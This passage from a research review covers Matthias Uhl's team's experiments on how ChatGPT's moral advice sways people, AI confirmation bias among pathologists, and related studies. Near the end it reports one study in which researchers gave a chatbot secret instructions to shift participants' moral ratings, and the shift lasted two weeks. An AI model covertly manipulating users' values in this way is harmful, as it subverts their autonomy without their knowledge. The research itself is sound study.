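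The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the researchers excluded everyone who could not correctly identify both the advisor and the advice afterwards. They had preregistered this exclusion, but the effect on all users could be smaller, since people who read a text carefully are probably easier to influence with it than people who skim it. People may also remember advice better if they agreed with it, in which case excluding those who forgot would exaggerate the effect.

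Participants read a transcript and could not ask questions, object or request the other side of the argument. A real conversation might make users more critical or persuade them more. The inconsistent answers came from a two-week-old chatbot, so they are poor evidence about later models. The finding about users depends less on the model, since the same problem arises whenever a chatbot gives bad advice in convincing prose.

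### The case for digital literacy

On 21 September 2023, the three presented their work at a seminar of the European Commission's Competence Centre on Behavioural Insights. They disputed assumptions in the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which treat trustworthiness as a condition for people to use AI, recommend human oversight and ask that people always know when they are dealing with a machine. They argued that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". In their view, regulation can help, but responsible use ultimately requires digital literacy, meaning that users understand how AI systems work and where they fail.

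Their slides went further, stating that it is mostly the AI that makes the decision. The friend-and-stranger experiments do not support this. Switching an algorithm's advice changed at most about a fifth of the choices, and most participants chose the stranger even when the algorithm approved of favouring the friend. "Placebo" is also too strong if it means that oversight has no effect, because none of the three studies compared outcomes with a human in the loop to those from a machine acting alone.

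In the ChatGPT paper, the three argued for digital literacy partly because they thought redesigning chatbots would not be enough. They considered having chatbots decline moral questions or give arguments on both sides. They thought this would help with famous cases such as the trolley problem but fail in everyday situations, where a chatbot may not recognise that a question is a moral one. They also noted that users can get around such rules. As an example of digital literacy, they suggested that people ask a chatbot for the opposing arguments.

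None of the experiments trained anyone in digital literacy, so they did not test whether such training works. The results even give some reason to doubt it, because participants who knew that an algorithm imitated criminals followed its advice anyway, although they already had the most important fact about its limits. Krügel and colleagues would reply that these participants did not understand enough to use that fact. This is plausible, but only an experiment that teaches this understanding could confirm it.

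### AI in medical diagnosis

Uhl studied these questions in medicine through the project *Responsibility Gaps in Human-Machine Interactions: The Ambivalence of Trust in AI* (ReGInA). His partners were Marc Aubreville, who works on medical image analysis at THI, and Alexis Fritz, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt. The Catholic University announced the project in March 2022 (Schulte Strathaus 2022), and it ended by 31 December 2024, according to bidt's *Responsibility Gaps in Human-Machine Interactions*. The institute also funded the project.

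The project examined how much trust in AI is appropriate for doctors who interpret medical images. Fritz said in Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that simply adding a human who is supposed to correct mistakes was "too naive". Uhl thought the public debate was lopsided because it was only about strengthening trust. He said in bidt's *Trust in AI for medical decisions* that everyone knows stories of drivers who follow their satnav up a one-way street while others honk at them.

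Uhl also argued there that it matters when people see the advice. People who judge before seeing the system's recommendation have set their own anchor and are more critical, while those who see the recommendation first tend to think they would have decided that way anyway. He based this on earlier work outside medicine.

The project's experiment with pathologists studied a different danger, which can arise even when doctors have formed their own view. If a doctor makes a mistake and the AI makes a similar one, the doctor may take the agreement as proof of being right. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They treat it as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Uhl and Krügel were among the 27 authors, and bidt lists the final version as a 2025 conference paper.

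The experiment had 28 participants, of whom 25 were pathologists and most had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this number because genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour material. If a pathologist overestimates it, a test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

Each participant judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with estimates from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, half the images had a ten-second timer and blurred after 7.5 seconds.

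Rosbach and colleagues first looked for false confirmation in cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For each additional point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. The researchers recognised that this alone is no sign of bias. An expert who always gave 61% of the weight to the first estimate and 39% to the AI's would produce the same pattern.

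They therefore compared how strongly each figure predicted the final estimate when the two were close and when they were far apart:

| | AI within 15 points of first estimate (78 cases) | AI further away (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the AI agreed with them, experts seemed to rely on it more and were more confident. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that AI can trigger confirmation bias, but the evidence is suggestive at best. When an expert's own figure and the AI's are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one the expert followed. A simpler measure of how far experts moved towards the AI differs much less between close and distant advice (0.55 and 0.49). The researchers also selected the two sets of cases by different rules, and no group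 repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may have come from practice or chance.

An expert can reasonably be more confident when the AI agrees, because two matching independent estimates are better evidence than one. The added confidence is a mistake, however, if the expert and the AI tend to fail on the same images, for instance because both struggle with badly stained tissue. Uhl's remarks on anchoring would suggest letting the doctor judge first, but this does not remove the danger, because the AI can then confirm the doctor's first judgment when both are wrong.

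Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but the link between the two distances weakened, from 0.65 without the timer to 0.56 with it. Overall reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (p = 0.005). They suggest that hurried experts follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, which is known as automation bias. The two changes may be the same effect, because anyone who gives the AI more weight overall ends up closer to its figure, which automatically weakens the link. The time pressure was also artificial, since the experiment set a countdown for each image, whereas pathologists normally hurry because many samples are waiting.

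## The Hohenheim chair and research since 2024

Uhl moved from Ingolstadt to the University of Hohenheim, where he took up the Chair of Economic and Social Ethics on 1 September 2024, according to the university's *Jahresbericht 2024*. The chair belongs to the Institute of Education, Work and Society. Uhl succeeded a retiring professor named Mell, and the university changed the subject of the post when it appointed him.

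The chair studies how large modern societies can enforce morality. The University of Hohenheim describes the approach as "incentive-compatible", meaning that people should not have to act against their own interests to do the right thing. This is the central idea of order ethics, which Uhl knew from his years with Lütge in Munich. The chair also studies how outcomes can differ from intentions. For instance, a company that pays staff a bonus for reporting errors may want safer work but give staff a reason to cause small errors.

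Michael Haiden and Raphael Max are on the academic staff, and Krügel and Anja Bodenschatz work on research projects. Much of the chair's work still concerns technology. Uhl's outline for *Technology Ethics*, a seminar that began on 15 October 2024, includes the questions of whether people should delegate ethical tasks to machines and how a recommender system should communicate uncertainty to a radiologist.

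### Advice without reasons

In the 2023 trolley experiment, ChatGPT always gave arguments for its advice, so participants may have followed it because they found the arguments convincing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this explanation in a preregistered vignette experiment with 1,269 participants. They ran the experiment in May 2023 and published the final version of the paper in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

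All participants judged the bridge dilemma after reading advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The eight conditions came from crossing three things:

- advice for or against the sacrifice
- advice with or without an ethical justification
- a label that attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor.

When the advice to make the sacrifice was attributed to ChatGPT, 70% of participants approved of the sacrifice if the advice came with reasons and 77% if it came without. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance. Even so, the reasons are unlikely to have raised approval by more than about three points. Participants who thought the advice came from a human moral advisor also did not accept it more readily when it came with reasons.

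Krügel and colleagues think that advice relieves people of an unpleasant choice, as they had suggested in the study with the opaque algorithm. They add that people can find a justification afterwards, so the advisor does not need to supply one.

The experiment varied the advice but not how unpleasant the decision was, so it cannot show that relief was the motive. The argument for pushing the stranger, that five lives are more than one, is also short and obvious. Participants who read a bare recommendation may have thought of it themselves and found it convincing, in which case reasons did persuade them. Others may have taken the advice as a hint about what most people think. The experiment again had no comparison group without advice, although 70% approval is unusually high for the bridge dilemma. The published version is more careful than the preprint. Its title uses "can still influence"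 where the preprint had "drives", and it presents an escape only as something that advice "might" offer.

In 2023 the three had called for digital literacy, which should help if people follow chatbots because they misunderstand them. But participants also followed a human advisor who gave no reasons, and knowing more about chatbots would not prevent that. *Justification optional* therefore also calls for ethical literacy, the ability to reason about moral questions from one's own considered convictions. Someone who has already thought about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five has less need to escape the dilemma by following advice. This inference is sensible if the relief explanation is right, but as with digital literacy, the experiment did not test the remedy.

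### Do chatbots still advise at random?

According to the preprint, a "stochastic parrot" without moral convictions has nothing to commend it as a moral advisor. Critics use the phrase for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. ChatGPT's inconsistent answers made the description somewhat plausible in 2022, but a later study that Uhl co-wrote gives reason to doubt that it still fits.

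In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini. The latter is a version of o1, which OpenAI designed to spend more time thinking before it answers. The researchers put the switch and bridge dilemmas to each model 1,000 times, in separate requests. The prompt named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?" The model had to answer yes or no and, to check that it had understood the case, give the number of people who would die.

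| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

"Other" answers avoided a clear yes or no, for example by pointing to the complexity of ethical choices. The refusals probably came from restrictions on violent content. Excluding refusals, 60% of o1-mini's answers to the bridge dilemma were in favour of pushing.

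Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives more utilitarian answers as its capacity grows. They suggest that counting lives may be easier for a model to implement than respecting rights. They worry that people trust ChatGPT as a brand and assume every update is an improvement, so a change in its moral leanings could influence many users without their noticing. They also cite research, including a study by Bodenschatz and Uhl, in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. If so, machine advice and human attitudes could reinforce each other.

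The gap between the two models is far too large to be chance, but comparing two models cannot establish a trend or its cause. They may have differed in size and training as well as in reasoning ability. Asking for the number of deaths may also have steered the answers towards counting, especially in a model that works through the question first. Both models were more than a year old when the paper appeared in December 2025. The researchers present the paper as a call for a larger programme with more models, dilemmas and prompts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) use a broader method of this kind in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They take 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict, for example by shifting the point of view or adding cues meant to persuade.

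When the wording stays the same, a model that gives the same answer 992 times out of 1,000 is not advising at random. The models of 2026 also work through hard problems step by step and can set out the considerations on both sides of a moral question, so the claim that chatbots cannot reason is out of date. Things that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments or the user's stated opinion, can still affect their moral judgments. Neither consistency nor reasoning ability settles whether they have moral convictions.

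The main finding of *Justification optional* is about how people react to a text, so it does not depend on any of this. The judgment that people are wrong to follow the advice does. If a chatbot reasons well, its advice may be better than what a user would have decided alone, which makes it harder to argue that chatbots corrupt their users' judgment. But as Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) note in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, many philosophers think that simply adopting someone else's moral view is a problem even when the view is correct, partly because it limits moral growth.

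Consistent advice also creates a risk because it pushes all users the same way, whereas the effects of inconsistent advice partly cancel out across a population. There is therefore still a case for ethical literacy, but it depends less on the claim that the advice is arbitrary.

### Tests by other teams

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a no-advice comparison, which Uhl's team had left out. In January 2024, 111 people in Japan judged both trolley dilemmas without advice. In February, another 1,814 people each made one of four decisions after reading advice written by GPT-4 but attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert.

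Without advice, 50.5% of participants approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma, and advice moved people in both directions. In the bridge dilemma, 22.5% approved without advice, and Ikeda found no significant effect of advice (p = 0.31). This conflicts with both of the Uhl team's ChatGPT experiments, in which advice influenced judgments on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may do little to overcome the strong negative feelings that the push arouses, and that Japanese participants may be especially hard to persuade in such cases. The test covered all five groups at once, so it could have missed a modest effect. The group without advice was also a separate, earlier sample that answered several tasks in a row, which makes comparisons with it less reliable.

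Ikeda also found that people who tend to fear making wrong decisions were more likely to say they would have chosen differently without the advice, which fits the idea of advice as an escape. Trust in AI made no difference. But this result relies on people knowing how the advice affected them, and the 2023 ChatGPT study gives reason to doubt that they do.

Landes and colleagues ran the closest test of whether reasons matter, using everyday conflicts. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for the selfish and the altruistic option in each conflict. In the first study, 189 participants read advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a fictitious philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice moved judgments about 13 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant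 difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. With so few participants, the two advisors' influence could still have differed by about ten points.

In the second study, 490 people talked to a chatbot set up to be either helpful or useless. When someone's teammates were not doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated its advice 71 points lower than the helpful version's on a 100-point scale. Yet when it then gave ordinary advice on one of the dilemmas, it was about as persuasive as the helpful version. In the third study, the chatbot gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, as Uhl's team had found, but absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

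Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot one answer at a time, because the advice "seems good enough". This supports the main finding of Uhl's team with different dilemmas and a newer model, but also qualifies it. If people only wanted to escape a hard choice, advice with a bad reason should work almost as well as advice with no reason. People seem to check the reasons at least for obvious nonsense, so they already have some of the ethical literacy that Uhl's team wants to promote.

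Several studies compare what people say about AI advisors with how they respond to the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. They had GPT-4 answer them after showing it one of Appiah's replies as an example. In a pilot study, participants who did not know the source preferred the AI's advice in 57% of cases. Among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, the figure was 55.5%, but that sample was too small to show a preference either way.

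The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. Those who saw only the dilemma wanted advice from an AI in 27% of cases. Those who read both answers and knew the sources preferred the AI's in 47% of cases, and those who did not know the sources preferred it in 54%. The increase from 27% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. The other two groups answered the same question, so they can be compared, and their results suggest that labeling the sources reduced the preference for the AI's answer by about seven percentage points.

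People have a modest bias against advice labelled as coming from an AI when they can compare it with an expert's, but the bias matters less when they have only one advisor. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human moral advice across four studies. This finding and the results of Landes and colleagues support Uhl's criticism of the European Commission's guidelines, because people can say that they trust an AI less and still follow its advice.

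All of Uhl's experiments on advice measured judgments right after participants had read a fixed text. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues studied live conversations and measured their effect again two weeks later. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

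Among the 47 people who returned, ratings in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. In the strictness cases, which only 26 of them had, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral cases did not change significantly. The effect thus lasted for two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that it also grew during that time, but neither of the later changes was statistically significant.

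The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something again. The neutral cases could not reveal this drift, because their average was already near the middle. The researchers say that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation. They also say that participants did not notice the manipulation, which they infer from similar ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were. But people can like a chatbot while knowing that it wants to persuade them. The study is some evidence that chatbots could have lasting effects on moral views, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, which do not have secret instructions to change a user's mind.

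### Cars, markets and the online self

Uhl has also continued to study moral attitudes outside AI advice. With Krügel, he surveyed about 11,000 people in eight countries on how automated vehicles should handle risk. A car might have to pass close to either a cyclist, with a 1% chance of killing them, or a parked van, with a 3% chance of scraping it. If the car only minimised the probability of an accident, it would pass close to the cyclist. The University of Hohenheim reports that people in all eight countries wanted cars to account for the severity of a possible accident as well as its probability, and that attitudes differed little between cultures.

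*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, a preprint listed in the University of Hohenheim's *Ausgewählte Publikationen*, covers eight countries. That is too few to establish a global consensus, but the result suggests that regulators may not need very different rules for different cultures. They would still have to decide how much weight to give severity. The study appeared in a transport research journal in November 2025.

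Krügel and Uhl studied commodification with the business ethicist Ingo Pies. Commodification means making something available to buy and sell, and philosophers have long argued about whether some things, such as kidneys, should be for sale. According to the University of Hohenheim, the study found that the public strongly disliked commodification in specific contexts, but that first considering whether it is legitimate in general can weaken this aversion.

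Another possibility is that people who have just approved of markets in general want to appear consistent. Even if the change comes from reflection, the later judgment is not necessarily better, because a person's dislike of a particular sale may be a good reason to qualify the general principle. This matters for ethical literacy because what people regard as their considered convictions may depend on which question they think about first.

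Uhl co-wrote *The inauthentic online self* (2025) with Joshua Knobe, a Yale philosopher who helped found experimental philosophy. The paper's subtitle, "Perceptions of naturalness drive judgments of authenticity", states the main result. If that is right, people may consider even a truthful online self inauthentic because the setting seems artificial.
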